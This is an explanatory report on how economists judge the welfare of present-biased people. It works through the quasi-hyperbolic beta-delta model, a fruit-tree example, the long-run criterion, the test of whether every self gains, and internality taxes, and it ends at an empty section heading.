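# How to judge the welfare of present-biased people: the long-run self, agreement among all selves, and psychological connectedness

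## What present bias is and why it leaves welfare undefined

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. It can lead people to plan to do the patient thing next week, then do the impatient thing when the time comes, even though they have learned nothing new. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) collects several demonstrations. When Read and van Leeuwen asked people to pick a snack for the following week, 74% picked fruit. When the snack was for the same day, 70% picked chocolate. In another experiment, very thirsty people chose between some juice now and twice as much in five minutes, and 60% took the smaller amount. When both options were delayed by twenty minutes, only 30% did.

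Behavioural economists have used present bias to explain undersaving, credit-card debt and unused gym memberships. Present bias also makes it hard to say whether a savings rule, a loan contract or a software assistant makes someone better off. Economists normally judge this by the person's own preferences, but a present-biased person has two sets of them.

### The model

Economists handle this by dividing the person into selves, one for each period. A self is the person as they are in that period, with the preferences they hold then. It is a modelling device, and nobody has to believe that a human being is literally a queue of different people. In the standard model the self at time t ranks possible futures by

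U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + ...]

Here u(t) is the utility of period t alone, meaning how good that period is to live through. δ (delta) is the ordinary discount factor, which applies again for each further period of delay. With δ = 0.99, a pleasure one period away counts for 99% of its value and a pleasure two periods away for about 98%. β (beta) is a second discount factor, which applies once to every period after the present one, however distant. If β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, the conventional model. If β is below 1, the person is present-biased.

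The reversal happens because β applies to every date after the present, and the present moves. The self at t gives the future dates t+1 and t+2 weights of βδ and βδ², so β cancels out and the later date counts δ times as much as the earlier one. Once t+1 becomes the present, the weights are 1 and βδ, so the later date counts only βδ times as much. With β = 1, the later date would count δ times as much on both occasions, and this reversal would not occur.

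A low δ cannot replace β in explaining impatience, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in *Present Bias*. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow has a yearly discount factor of 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026. That person would care nearly 40 times as much about now as about a year from now, which nobody does. People can be noticeably impatient over a day and only moderately impatient over a year only if they give extra weight to the present.

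Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if their tastes and means turn out as they expected. Strotz showed that, when the discount depends on how far off a date is, they will do so only if the discount rate is constant. Anyone else can either bind their future behaviour in advance or settle for the best plan among those they will follow. The β-δ formula came twelve years later, in Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), where it described altruism between generations rather than conflict within a person. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to one consumer, whose successive selves are players in a game. Laibson called the discounting "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that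 psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people.

Economists adopted the formula largely because it is easy to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin have since come to think it also fits the psychology better than a true hyperbola, because nearly all of the inconsistency seems to concern the immediate present. They concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the two.

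### The fruit example

This report uses a small example throughout, adapted from *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014). A person owns a tree that produces one new fruit every day except the last. A fruit is worth 1/2 if eaten the day it appears and 1 if eaten the next day, when it is ripe. After that it rots. The person has δ = 1, which means no ordinary discounting, and β = 0.4. There is also a day 0, before the first fruit appears, when the person can make plans but has nothing to eat.

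On day 0, eating the first fruit as soon as it appears and waiting for it to ripen are both in the future, so β discounts them equally. Eating it as soon as it appears is worth 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the person plans to wait. On day 1, when the fruit has appeared, eating it immediately is worth the full 0.5 and waiting is still worth 0.4, so the person eats it.

The commitment plan is the path the person would choose on day 0 if they could bind their later selves. The actual path is what happens when each self decides in turn. Written as the utility enjoyed on day 1, day 2 and so on, they look like this:

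| Version | Commitment plan | Actual path |
|---|---|---|
| Two days, one fruit | (0, 1) | (1/2, 0) |
| Three days, two fruits | (0, 1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

In the longer version, eating one fruit doesn't affect the next, so the person faces the same decision on day 2 as on day 1 and makes the same choice.

The person's plan and behaviour differ only when the immediate reward is smaller than the delayed one but larger than β times the delayed one. If the unripe fruit had been worth less than 0.4, they would have planned to wait and then waited. If it had been worth more than 1, they would have planned to eat it at once and done so.

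### Foresight and commitment devices

A sophisticated person correctly predicts how present-biased they will be. A naive person expects no future bias and so expects to carry out today's plans. A partially naive person expects some bias but underestimates it, believing that their future β will lie somewhere between its true value and 1. In Laibson's lecture, the sophisticated smoker admits that they won't quit next week but wishes they would, while the naive smoker is sure they will, despite years of failed attempts.

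All of these people eat the same fruit from the tree on the same days, because the choice on day 1 does not depend on any forecast about day 2. But they expect different things. On day 0 the sophisticated owner predicts (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the naive owner predicts (0, 1, 1). A partially naive owner may predict correctly or incorrectly. One who thinks their future β will be 0.45 still predicts correctly that they will eat early, since 0.45 is less than the 0.5 on offer. One who thinks it will be 0.6 wrongly predicts patience, the same mistake the naive owner makes.

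Foresight does change behaviour when a commitment device is available, meaning an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices. A sophisticated owner on day 0 would welcome a locked gate that kept them from each fruit until it was ripe. A naive owner would see no use for the gate and would not pay for it. Laibson's examples include software that blocks distracting websites, and a promise to pay each of three colleagues $1,000 if a draft was not finished by Friday night. Strotz chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months rather than nine, even though this meant forgoing interest.

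Assets that are hard to sell can also bind a person's future self, though less visibly. Laibson (1997) compares them to the goose that laid golden eggs, valuable over the years but costly to cash in today, and estimates that they made up over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. That figure is weak evidence of how many people want to be bound, since people also hold houses and pensions for other reasons. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that someone who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be rationing a future self they distrust, or may believe each time that they will not want many.

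### How large the bias is

A β of 0.4 simplifies the arithmetic, but it is lower than most estimates, and a lower β means a stronger bias. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Within the non-monetary group, people were less biased about effort than about things they consume.

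For effort, individual results mostly put β between 0.8 and 0.95. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants wanted 10–12% fewer tasks when the work started immediately than when it fell on any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. When they predicted their own choices, they showed little awareness of this tendency.

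Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, looked at experiments in which people divide a budget of money or work between an earlier and a later date. They found an average present-bias parameter of 0.88 to 0.91 for effort and close to 1 for money. They also found signs that researchers report present bias more readily than its absence. Two corrections for this put the effort estimate at 0.90 and 0.93, while another put it at 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Imai and colleagues settle on the range from 0.90 to 0.93, but it is based on only nine studies of effort.

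The high estimates of β for money do not show that people are patient about money, because discounting applies to when a person enjoys or suffers something, not to when they are paid. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a person who can save and borrow should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate and then spend when they like, so we cannot infer β from their choice unless they are short of cash. For questions of welfare, the estimates for effort and consumption are the better guide.

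Even those estimates may understate present bias. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide roughly thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those they made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If that result holds up, experiments that leave it to chance whether a given choice takes effect have understated the bias.

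Any value of β also applies to a particular length of period. A month's spending may be the net result of thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that an economist who treats the month as a single decision will estimate a very large bias. Separating β from δ is also hard. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), data on people's choices can give a precise estimate of the product βδ while leaving each factor uncertain. This is a problem for any welfare standard that keeps δ and discards β, because it needs a separate estimate of δ.

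If β were 0.75 instead of 0.4, the fruit owner would break the plan only if the unripe fruit were worth more than three-quarters as much as the ripe one. A mild bias changes only close decisions. But close decisions can arise every day, and the puzzle about welfare is the same at any β below 1.

### Why choices stop settling the matter

Economists usually infer what is better for a person from what the person chooses. If someone chooses tea over coffee, they conclude that the person is better off with tea, without having to judge the drinks on their merits. This inference depends on the person ranking the options the same way as long as the facts stay the same. But the fruit owner chooses the ripe fruit on day 0 and the unripe one on day 1, even though nothing about the fruit, or about what they know, has changed.

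Neither of the two choices is clearly a mistake, because each self has a complete and coherent ranking and acts on it. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person at odds with themselves over time. He concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should decide what is good for them, has no meaning here, and compared such a person to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each brother cares about all of them, in differing degrees. Every year the oldest brother divides up the income and then dies. To say what the family wants, one must first decide how to weigh the brothers' preferences against one another.

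One option is to let the latest choice count, since the person making it is the one who is there. But then a locked gate harms its owner exactly when it does what they installed it to do. Letting the earliest choice count has drawn at least as much criticism. Caliendo and Findley quote Gul and Pesendorfer, who find it odd for a planner to protect the interests of former selves who no longer exist, and Rubinstein, who asks why the first self's utility should be the basis for welfare. Checking whether the person pays for the gate doesn't help, because the day-0 self makes that purchase and it only reflects the opinion already in dispute.

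In the three-day version, the person wants (0, 1, 1) on day 0. On day 1 they would most like (1/2, 0, 1), which means eating that day's fruit and being patient about the next day's. They end up with (1/2, 1/2, 0), because on day 2 they reason about the second fruit just as they did about the first on day 1. An observer who inferred the person's preferences from that path would credit them with a plan they held on neither day 0 nor day 1.

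Observing more choices will not settle how the selves should count, so judging welfare requires a further principle. There are three candidates. The long-run criterion, which O'Donoghue and Rabin favour, judges a life by the δ-discounted sum of each period's utility and leaves out β. The Pareto standard approves a change only if it makes at least one self better off and no self worse off, each judged by its own preferences. The third comes from philosophical work on personal identity and takes the division into selves more literally. It weights the interests of different stages of a life by their psychological connectedness, the degree to which they share memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and character.

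## Judging by the long-run self

The long-run criterion scores a life by its δ-discounted utility:

W = Σ δ^(t−1) u(t) = u(1) + δu(2) + δ²u(3) + ...

β does not appear in the formula, but it still affects the result, because it affects what the person does. An economist therefore applies the criterion in two steps. They use β to predict the path that the person will follow under some rule or contract, and then calculate W for that path without it. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) states the general principle: score an intervention by the utility that people accumulate while behaving as they really would under it. A savings account that suits a patient person may score badly if its present-biased owners will empty it in the first week.

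The fruit owner has δ = 1, so W is the simple sum of the daily payoffs. Over two days, waiting gives 0 + 1 = 1 and eating at once gives 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. Over three days, the commitment plan (0, 1, 1) gives 2 and the actual path (1/2, 1/2, 0) gives 1. A locked gate that made the owner wait would therefore add 1/2 to W over two days and 1 over three. The formula also gives scores to paths the owner would never follow, such as the day-1 self's favorite, (1/2, 0, 1), which scores 1.5.

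An economist who judges welfare by W accepts any impatience that comes from δ and rejects only the part that comes from β. If the owner had β = 1 and δ = 0.4, for example, eating the first fruit at once would be worth 0.5 and waiting would be worth 0.4, so eating early would be the right choice by this criterion.

### The first self and the imagined planner

*Internalities and Paternalism* (Rasmusen, 2008) distinguishes two versions of this standard that economists use. In one, they maximise the utility of the earliest self, as that self sees it. In the other, they imagine a planner who exists before the first period and enjoys nothing while planning. The planner may have the same β as everyone else, but every period lies in the planner's future, so β applies equally to them all and cancels out.

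In the fruit example, the day-0 self is such a planner, because there is nothing to eat on day 0. Suppose instead that the story began on day 1, with the first fruit already on the tree. The earliest self would then value (1/2, 0, 1) at 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and (0, 1, 1) at 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it would eat the first fruit. An imagined planner would still value those paths at 1.5 and 2, and would wait.

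The two versions differ only in how they treat the first period, so over a long life the difference is small. With thirty days and 29 fruits, the planner's favourite path scores 29, the first self's favourite scores 28.5, and the actual path scores 14.5. Caliendo and Findley report that the two plans for saving are also almost indistinguishable unless β is unrealistically low or the model has only a few periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the imagined planner version, which is also the one that the formula for W expresses.

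### Reasons for leaving out β

One reason to trust the planner is that every self shares the planner's view about all later periods. In the three-day example, the day-0 and day-1 selves both want the second fruit left to ripen. Only the day-2 self, who could eat it immediately, wants it unripe. Similarly, only the day-1 self wants the first fruit unripe. So the weights in W are the person's own, and each self departs from them only when its own immediate pleasure is involved.

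That is a good argument against the complaint that economists have invented the planner's preferences, but a weaker one for letting those preferences prevail. The one self who disagrees is also the one who would have to go without, and being outvoted by the other selves doesn't show that this self was wrong to want what it did.

A stronger claim is that β is an error. On this view there is one person, who irrationally overrates whatever is immediate, and W represents this person's real interests. Leaving out β then corrects the mistake.

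In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood what they were choosing between and would choose differently if they understood it. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps into the road and gets hit by a car coming from the right. They make a similar case about addiction, citing neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use damages the system by which the brain learns which cues predict rewards, so that a choice made in the presence of those cues rests on bad information. They would rely instead on choices made away from those cues, such as advance commitments. But the fruit owner knows what both fruits taste like and when each will be ready, so eating early is not a mistake by this test. Anyone who calls β an error in such a case needs other evidence.

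Choices alone cannot justify judging welfare by the long-run self. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, lists six readings of the β-δ model that all predict the same behaviour but support different conclusions about welfare. In one reading, the person's real interests discount each further period by βδ, and an irrational anxiety about the distant future makes them overrate it when they plan. Bernheim calls this "future bias". The fruit owner's true discount factor would then be 0.4 a day. The commitment plan (0, 1, 1) would be worth 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56 and the actual path (1/2, 1/2, 0) would be worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the owner would be right to eat early and the gate would do harm.

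O'Donoghue and Rabin's calculation about compound discounting also provides a decent reply to this. If a person has a daily β of 0.83 and a δ close to 1, future bias implies that a day one month away matters less than half a percent as much to their real interests as today does. That is hard to believe of anyone with a normal life ahead of them, so future bias looks like a poor general account of welfare, even though no experiment on choice could refute it.

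In another of Bernheim's readings, which is harder to dismiss, a patient "planner" bargains over each decision with a "doer" who cares only about the present, and β measures the planner's bargaining power. Bernheim points out that the two could equally be spouses. If they were, few people would say that only the patient spouse's welfare counts. Bernheim thinks brain scans do not help much. Even if a scan showed that one region responds to immediate rewards and another to delayed ones, it would not show which response reflects the person's preference and which interferes with it.

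Bernheim and Rangel offer some support of a different kind for the criterion. They consider a person dividing a fixed amount of wealth over a lifetime, and set aside choices made in stages because those don't reflect a single point of view. Using only choices in which the person settles the whole spending path at once, they prove that just one path is best, the one the first self would choose. This path is close to the long-run optimum if the first period is short.

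The result holds because nobody can choose their own past, so later selves' choices cannot reveal how much they care about it. For any path other than the first self's favourite, one can therefore imagine attitudes to the past on which every later self would agree to switch. The first self prevails because it is the only one with no past to be uncertain about. This makes the criterion methodologically less arbitrary, but it does not show that the first self is a better judge of the person's good.

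### Taxing an internality

The criterion is most clearly useful for taxing harmful goods. An internality is a future cost that a person's choice imposes on themselves and that they underweight when choosing. The term is modeled on "externality", a cost that falls on other people.

In Rasmusen's model, smoking gives a person one unit of pleasure now and causes α units of harm in the next period. The person smokes if 1 is greater than βδα. The planner, for whom both periods are in the future, approves if 1 is greater than δα. With δ = 0.95 and β = 0.75, the person smokes if the harm is below 1.40, but the planner approves only if it is below 1.05. If the harm is between those figures, the person smokes even though they would have ruled it out in advance.

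A tax can close this gap. Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $6 to produce and sell, and does $4 of harm to the buyer later. With β = 0.75 and δ = 1, the buyer counts only $3 of the harm, so the pack seems to cost $9 instead of its full $10. Someone who values the pack at $9.50 will buy it and end up 50 cents worse off. A $1 tax raises the apparent cost to $10, and that person stops buying. Someone who values it at $11 still buys it, as they should.

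In general, a buyer facing a price p and a future harm h acts as if the cost were p + βh, when it is p + h. A tax of (1 − β)h makes up the difference. This tax is sensitive to β. If β were 0.9 instead of 0.75, the right tax on this pack would be 40 cents.

This formula assumes that the buyer feels the payment immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it is usually more natural to assume that money spent today reduces later consumption. In that case the buyer discounts the price and the tax as well as the harm. They buy if the pleasure exceeds β(p + tax + h), and the corrective tax becomes (1 − β)(p + h)/β. For the same pack, that tax is $3.33, more than three times as high. Even an economist who knows β and h exactly can therefore set a tax that is far from correct if they misjudge when the buyer feels the payment.

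A single tax also falls on people who have no present bias. Rasmusen reports that O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) found that such taxes may hurt these people very little while helping biased people a great deal. If the tax on the pack is 10 cents, an unbiased person who stops buying it because of the tax valued it at between $10 and $10.10, so loses at most 10 cents. A biased person who stops buying it valued it at between $9 and $9.10, so avoids a loss of at least 90 cents. The first few cents of tax therefore do some good even if biased buyers are a minority, but this advantage shrinks as the tax rises. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), whose model Rasmusen builds on, conclude that the best cigarette tax is large if the goal is to maximise the first self's utility.

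The long-run criterion does not protect the later self as such. A smoker with β = 1 and δ = 0.5 will accept a harm of 1.9 tomorrow for a pleasure of 1 today, and the planner will agree. Rasmusen objects that the criterion disregards the wishes of both the self who smokes and the self who later falls ill.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Gul and Pesendorfer, and also Rubinstein, raised the objection that the standard favours a former self for no good reason. Rubinstein was only reporting it and, according to Caliendo and Findley, does not agree with it. The objection still deserves an answer, because if a person is a series of selves, it is not obvious that the earliest self's preferences should override those of the others.

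Rasmusen gives the best reply to the complaint about former selves. The early self's choice matters because it is made before the rewards or costs are immediate, which economists call choosing at arm's length. On this view the standard favours arm's-length choices, whichever self makes them, so the day-1 self has as much authority over the second fruit as the day-0 self does. It also means that the standard gives no weight to a taste for the immediate. Rasmusen thinks this is reasonable, but notes that economists do not ordinarily declare people's tastes illegitimate.

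The reply does not justify discounting by δ. With δ = 0.9, W gives the first day a weight of 1 and the third day a weight of 0.81, but the day-3 self may care about its own day at least as much as about a day that is over. So selves can disagree even when β = 1 and nobody breaks a plan. Building on this point, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats the selves as in conflict unless they rank whole histories identically, and proves that measuring welfare by the first self's utility can then violate a Pareto condition. Anyone who defends W has to explain why the view from the beginning should fix the ordinary discounting too. The answer matters little when δ is close to 1 and the stretch of time is short, but it may matter a good deal for retirement saving.

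Bernheim and Rangel show that we cannot settle the matter by asking people which of their choices they would like others to respect. Suppose someone would choose y over x the day before, and x over y when the moment comes. We have to ask them before the moment arrives, since after that there is nothing left to decide. Their answer is therefore itself an arm's-length choice, so it is not a neutral way to decide between an arm's-length choice and one made in the moment. The fruit owner who is asked on day 0 will naturally favor the day-0 choice. Asking whether to respect that answer raises the same problem again, and there is no natural place to stop. The answers might even form a cycle.

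Bernheim and Rangel also present the opposing case. Some people hold that choosing in advance protects a decision from the impulses that cause lapses of self-control. Others hold that people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them, and that they intellectualise it from a distance. People's choices fit both views equally well. A defender of the long-run criterion must therefore rely on something other than choice, such as evidence that people misjudge what they are getting, or the ethical view that the timing of a pleasure should matter little.

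Whitman and Rizzo go further and doubt that the planner is any more rational than the doer. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* quotes their claim that the preferences paternalists consider truer "are often just as questionable on behavioral grounds, if not more so". Read, who ran the snack experiment with van Leeuwen, has also asked why anyone should side with the planner. These doubts have some merit, since O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves describe "projection bias", in which people mispredict their future tastes. Someone who has just eaten a large breakfast may plan a very small lunch, and when they abandon the plan at noon, the plan may have been the mistake.

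But this objection applies to enforcing plans, which the long-run criterion does not require. W contains the utility that a person actually gets in each period, whatever the planner expected. Suppose the owner turns out to be very hungry on day 1, so that the unripe fruit is worth 1.2 to them that day, while the ripe one would still be worth 1 on day 2. Eating at once then scores 1.2 and waiting scores 1, so the day-0 plan to wait was wrong by the planner's own standard. In practice, somebody has to know the 1.2, and a regulator who writes a rule in advance usually knows less about it than the hungry person does.

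### Two views that keep the person whole

All of these arguments rely on the assumption that a person who plans one thing and does another has two sets of preferences. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) reject that assumption. In their model, a person has one unchanging set of preferences, which covers menus of options as well as the options themselves, so the person can dislike having an option available.

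Their example is someone deciding in the morning where to have lunch. They would like to eat a vegetarian dish, but know that they will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how good each meal would be if it were the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. At lunchtime the person picks the meal with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers the person's utility by the gap between the v of the most tempting meal and the v of the chosen one.

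Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5. If the menu has both, the person still chooses the vegetarian dish, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2. But the menu is now worth 5 − 2 = 3, because resisting the hamburger lowers their welfare by 2. Removing the hamburger therefore makes them better off, even though they would not have eaten it.

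If the hamburger is more tempting, with v = 4, its u + v rises to 6 and the person gives in. The menu is then worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the menu of a restaurant that serves only hamburgers. Removing the hamburger now raises the menu's value from 2 to 5.

Gul and Pesendorfer see an advantage here for their temptation model over models with several selves. With several selves, taking away a hamburger that the lunchtime self wants always makes that self worse off, so it is never a clear improvement. In the temptation model, taking it away makes nobody worse off. As Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) explain in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, their model can reproduce, in finite settings, all the behaviour that the time-inconsistency approach generates, so behaviour will rarely decide between the two. Their model also allows for people who feel a temptation and resist it.

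The model does not fully avoid the argument about arm's-length choice. It still identifies a person's welfare from the menus they prefer in the morning, and it assumes that they can choose between menus without feeling tempted. But the person no longer has a lunchtime ranking that conflicts with the morning one.

Bernheim raises the deeper problem that choices may not reveal well-being at all once it depends on what else was available. Someone who splits a prize equally with a partner, purely to avoid guilt, might be happier if a third party imposed the selfish division on them. We couldn't find this out by offering them the choice, because they would then be responsible for the result. Similarly, a person might choose the vegetarian restaurant in the morning out of guilt, but enjoy lunch more if a colleague made them go to the other one.

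Sugden also avoids dividing the person into separate selves, but in a different way. Bernheim and Rangel list him among those who responded to incoherent choices by no longer basing welfare judgments on preference. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposes judging how much a person is free to choose. A set of options is better than any smaller set it contains, whatever the person picks and whether or not their choices agree over time. On this view, someone who planned to wait for the ripe fruit and then ate the unripe one has changed their mind, and no one else needs to decide which decision was authentic.

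The three standards give different verdicts on removing the hamburger from the menu. Here the long-run criterion scores each meal by its u:

| Standard | Person who would resist | Person who would give in |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | No change | Gain of 3 |
| Temptation model | Gain of 2 | Gain of 3 |
| Opportunity standard | Loss | Loss |

Sugden's standard requires no estimate of β and does not authorize a planner to act on a wrong one. But it is hard to apply to commitment devices. If the fruit owner can buy a locked gate on day 0, they have one more option that day and, if they buy it, one fewer the next. Counting options does not settle whether such gates should be sold. It also does not settle most policy questions, because a new rule usually removes some options and adds others, so neither the old set of options nor the new one contains the other.

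### Mistaking caution or need for bias

Both steps of the long-run method depend on having the right β. Sometimes a person with no present bias behaves as if they had it, and the method then leads to a harmful recommendation.

Risk can produce the same pattern. Suppose a stallholder offers a customer an unripe fruit today, worth 1/2, or a ripe one tomorrow, worth 1. The customer has β = 1 and δ = 1, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that the stallholder keeps promises. Taking the fruit today is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.4, so the customer takes it today. The stallholder then offers a choice for next week between an unripe fruit on Monday and a ripe one on Tuesday. Both options now depend on the promise, so they are worth 0.2 and 0.4, and the customer chooses to wait. These are the same figures as in the fruit owner's example, with distrust in place of β. An economist who mistook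 the reversal for present bias would value waiting at 1 and taking the fruit today at 1/2. Making the customer wait would then cut their expected benefit from 0.5 to 0.4.

O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that this affects experiments, since people may see a payment today as certain and a later one as doubtful or more trouble to collect. Some researchers remove this difference by delaying every payment, but if present bias concerns only the immediate present, the delay removes the bias too. A better test is to follow the same person over time. Once the stallholder turns up as promised on Monday, the cautious customer has reason to trust them and should still be willing to wait for Tuesday, whereas a present-biased customer will want the Monday fruit no matter how reliable the stallholder has been.

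Urgent need can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose someone borrows $100 and repays $115 two weeks later. If the money only brought forward some ordinary spending, the loan would make sense only to a person who valued a dollar two weeks away at 87 cents or less today. But if the $100 prevents a $60 late fee, even an unbiased borrower comes out $45 ahead, and a rule that blocked the loan to protect their long-run self would cost them that $45. This is one reason payday lending is hard to judge from the interest rate alone.

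Economists can make the same error when they compare people. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that some people smoke more than others mainly because they like cigarettes more, paid less for them, or had friends who smoked when they were young. If so, a heavy smoker may have the same β as a light one. An economist who infers a low β from heavy smoking will then overstate the internality per pack and set the tax too high for the people who pay it most often.

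## Testing whether every self gains

When selves disagree, the long-run criterion overrides one of them. The Pareto standard instead gives each self a veto, so only Pareto improvements pass, meaning changes that help at least one self and harm none. Economists use the same test for changes that affect different people, and it appeals to them in both cases because nobody has to decide whose preferences matter more.

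To run the test, an economist predicts what the person will do with and without the change, then calculates U(t) for every self in both cases. This also requires an assumption about how much a self cares about days that are already over. Economists usually assume it doesn't care at all, so U(t) counts only the present and the future.

The fruit owner waits if there is a locked gate and eats early if there isn't. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the owner's selves value these two paths as follows.

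| Self | Two days, waiting | Two days, eating early | Three days, waiting | Three days, eating early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Day 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Day 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Day 3 | – | – | 1 | 0 |

Over two days, the gate fails the test that every self gains, because it makes the day-1 self worse off by 0.1. It still meets the long-run criterion, since W rises from 1/2 to 1. Over three days, every self gains and the gate meets both standards.

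In the longer version, the day-1 self is as impatient as before and still loses 0.1 by leaving the first fruit alone. But the gate also restrains the day-2 self, and the day-1 self wants the second fruit left to ripen. It values that fruit at 0.4 ripe and 0.2 unripe, so it gains 0.2 from the second fruit and 0.1 overall. The day-2 self also gives up an unripe fruit, but it gets the ripe one left from the day before.

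### How many decisions it takes

Caliendo and Findley turn this into a general threshold. Suppose the unripe fruit is worth a, the ripe one is worth b, and there are T days. Only the day-1 self can object to waiting, because every later self inherits a ripe fruit. The day-1 self loses a − βb on its own fruit and gains β(b − a) on each of the T − 2 fruits that come later. It therefore prefers waiting if

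T > 2 + (a − βb) / (β(b − a))

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.1/0.2 = 2.5, so three days are enough. If the unripe fruit were worth 3/4, the owner would need six days. With β = 0.1, they would need 11 days for the original fruit and 29 for the one worth 3/4 unripe. If the tree lives forever, waiting passes the test at any β.

For the milder bias that experiments find, the threshold is usually low. With β = 0.75 and an unripe fruit worth 0.8, three days are enough. The threshold rises when the unripe fruit is nearly as good as the ripe one. At 0.95, the owner needs eight days, because she then gains so little from each later fruit.

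Caliendo and Findley explain the result in terms of power, since one self can largely get its way when there are few of them. Over two days the actual path, (1/2, 0), is what the day-1 self wants. Over six days that self's favourite path is (1/2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which differs from the commitment plan only on the first two days but from the actual path on every day except the first. Each extra day leaves its disagreement with the plan at 0.1 and adds 0.2 to its disagreement with the actual path. The more selves there are, the more easily they can agree that the plan is better than the actual path, even though each would still like an exception for itself.

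The threshold also depends on β. Over three days, waiting passes only if β is above 1/3. An owner with β = 0.3 behaves the same way and forgoes just as much W, but their day-1 self would value waiting at 0.6 and eating early at 0.65. The selves of the most biased people are therefore the least likely to agree to a remedy.

The result fails if each self cares only about its own period. The day-1 self then compares half a fruit with nothing, and the number of later fruits makes no difference to it. The result also doesn't support restricting a single decision, such as whether to eat one particular fruit. In the published version of their paper, Caliendo and Findley suggest that the worry about sacrificing some selves to the original plan matters most when there are very few sequential choices.

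Economists had found such agreement among selves before, mainly in models of saving. Caliendo and Findley credit Laibson (1996) with showing that, over an infinite future, every self prefers the saving rate the person would have committed to at the start. They also cite Goldman (1979), who studied how fast people with changing tastes consume. Caliendo and Findley add the connection between this agreement and the number of decisions. More recently, Borissov and coauthors studied the constant saving rate a person would choose by asking how they would want every future self to act. This rate is higher than the one a sophisticated person actually reaches, and the resulting path is better for every self.

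The plan can also come from the day-1 self. Feigenbaum and Raei (2023), in *How the Future Shapes Consumption with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, derive conditions under which every self prefers the consumption plan made in the first period of life to what the person goes on to do. In the fruit tree example, the day-1 self's favourite path needs one more day than the day-0 plan for every self to gain. Over three days, that path is (1/2, 0, 1), which gives the day-2 self 0.4 instead of 0.5 because that self has to wait without having inherited a ripe fruit. Over four days, the day-2 self gets 0.8 instead of 0.7.

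### Dividing a cake

Savings run down, unlike a tree that keeps producing fruit, so Caliendo and Findley also consider a cake of fixed size that the person can eat over T days. Eating an amount c gives utility log(c), so each extra mouthful adds less than the one before.

With δ = 1, the commitment plan divides the cake equally. With β = 0.5 and four days, the person actually eats 40% of it on the first day, then 30%, 20% and 10%. Four days is the shortest horizon at which every self prefers equal slices. The day-1 self gains so little that it would give up only about 0.3% of the cake to secure the equal division.

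Caliendo and Findley also vary how much the selves care about the past. They multiply the utility of every past day by a backward discount factor γ (gamma), where 0 means indifference and 1 means that a past pleasure counts as much as a present one. This is the smallest number of days at which all the selves prefer the commitment plan:

| Value of β | Past ignored (γ = 0) | Past discounted like the future (γ = β) | Past counted in full (γ = 1) |
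|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 0.3 or 0.4 | 5 days | 5 days | 8 days |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 | 4 days | 4 days | 8 days |

Giving the past full weight raises the threshold because one more self then objects. In the four-day case with β = 0.5, the day-2 self would fully enjoy remembering the large slice eaten on day 1, and would rather keep that memory than have an equal division.

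Even when all the selves gain, they may gain very different amounts. For a week with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, Caliendo and Findley calculate that the day-1 self would give up 0.85% of the cake for the commitment plan. The day-7 self would give up 33.66% if it doesn't care about the past, and 6.60% if it discounts the past as it discounts the future.

### Every Pareto improvement raises long-run utility

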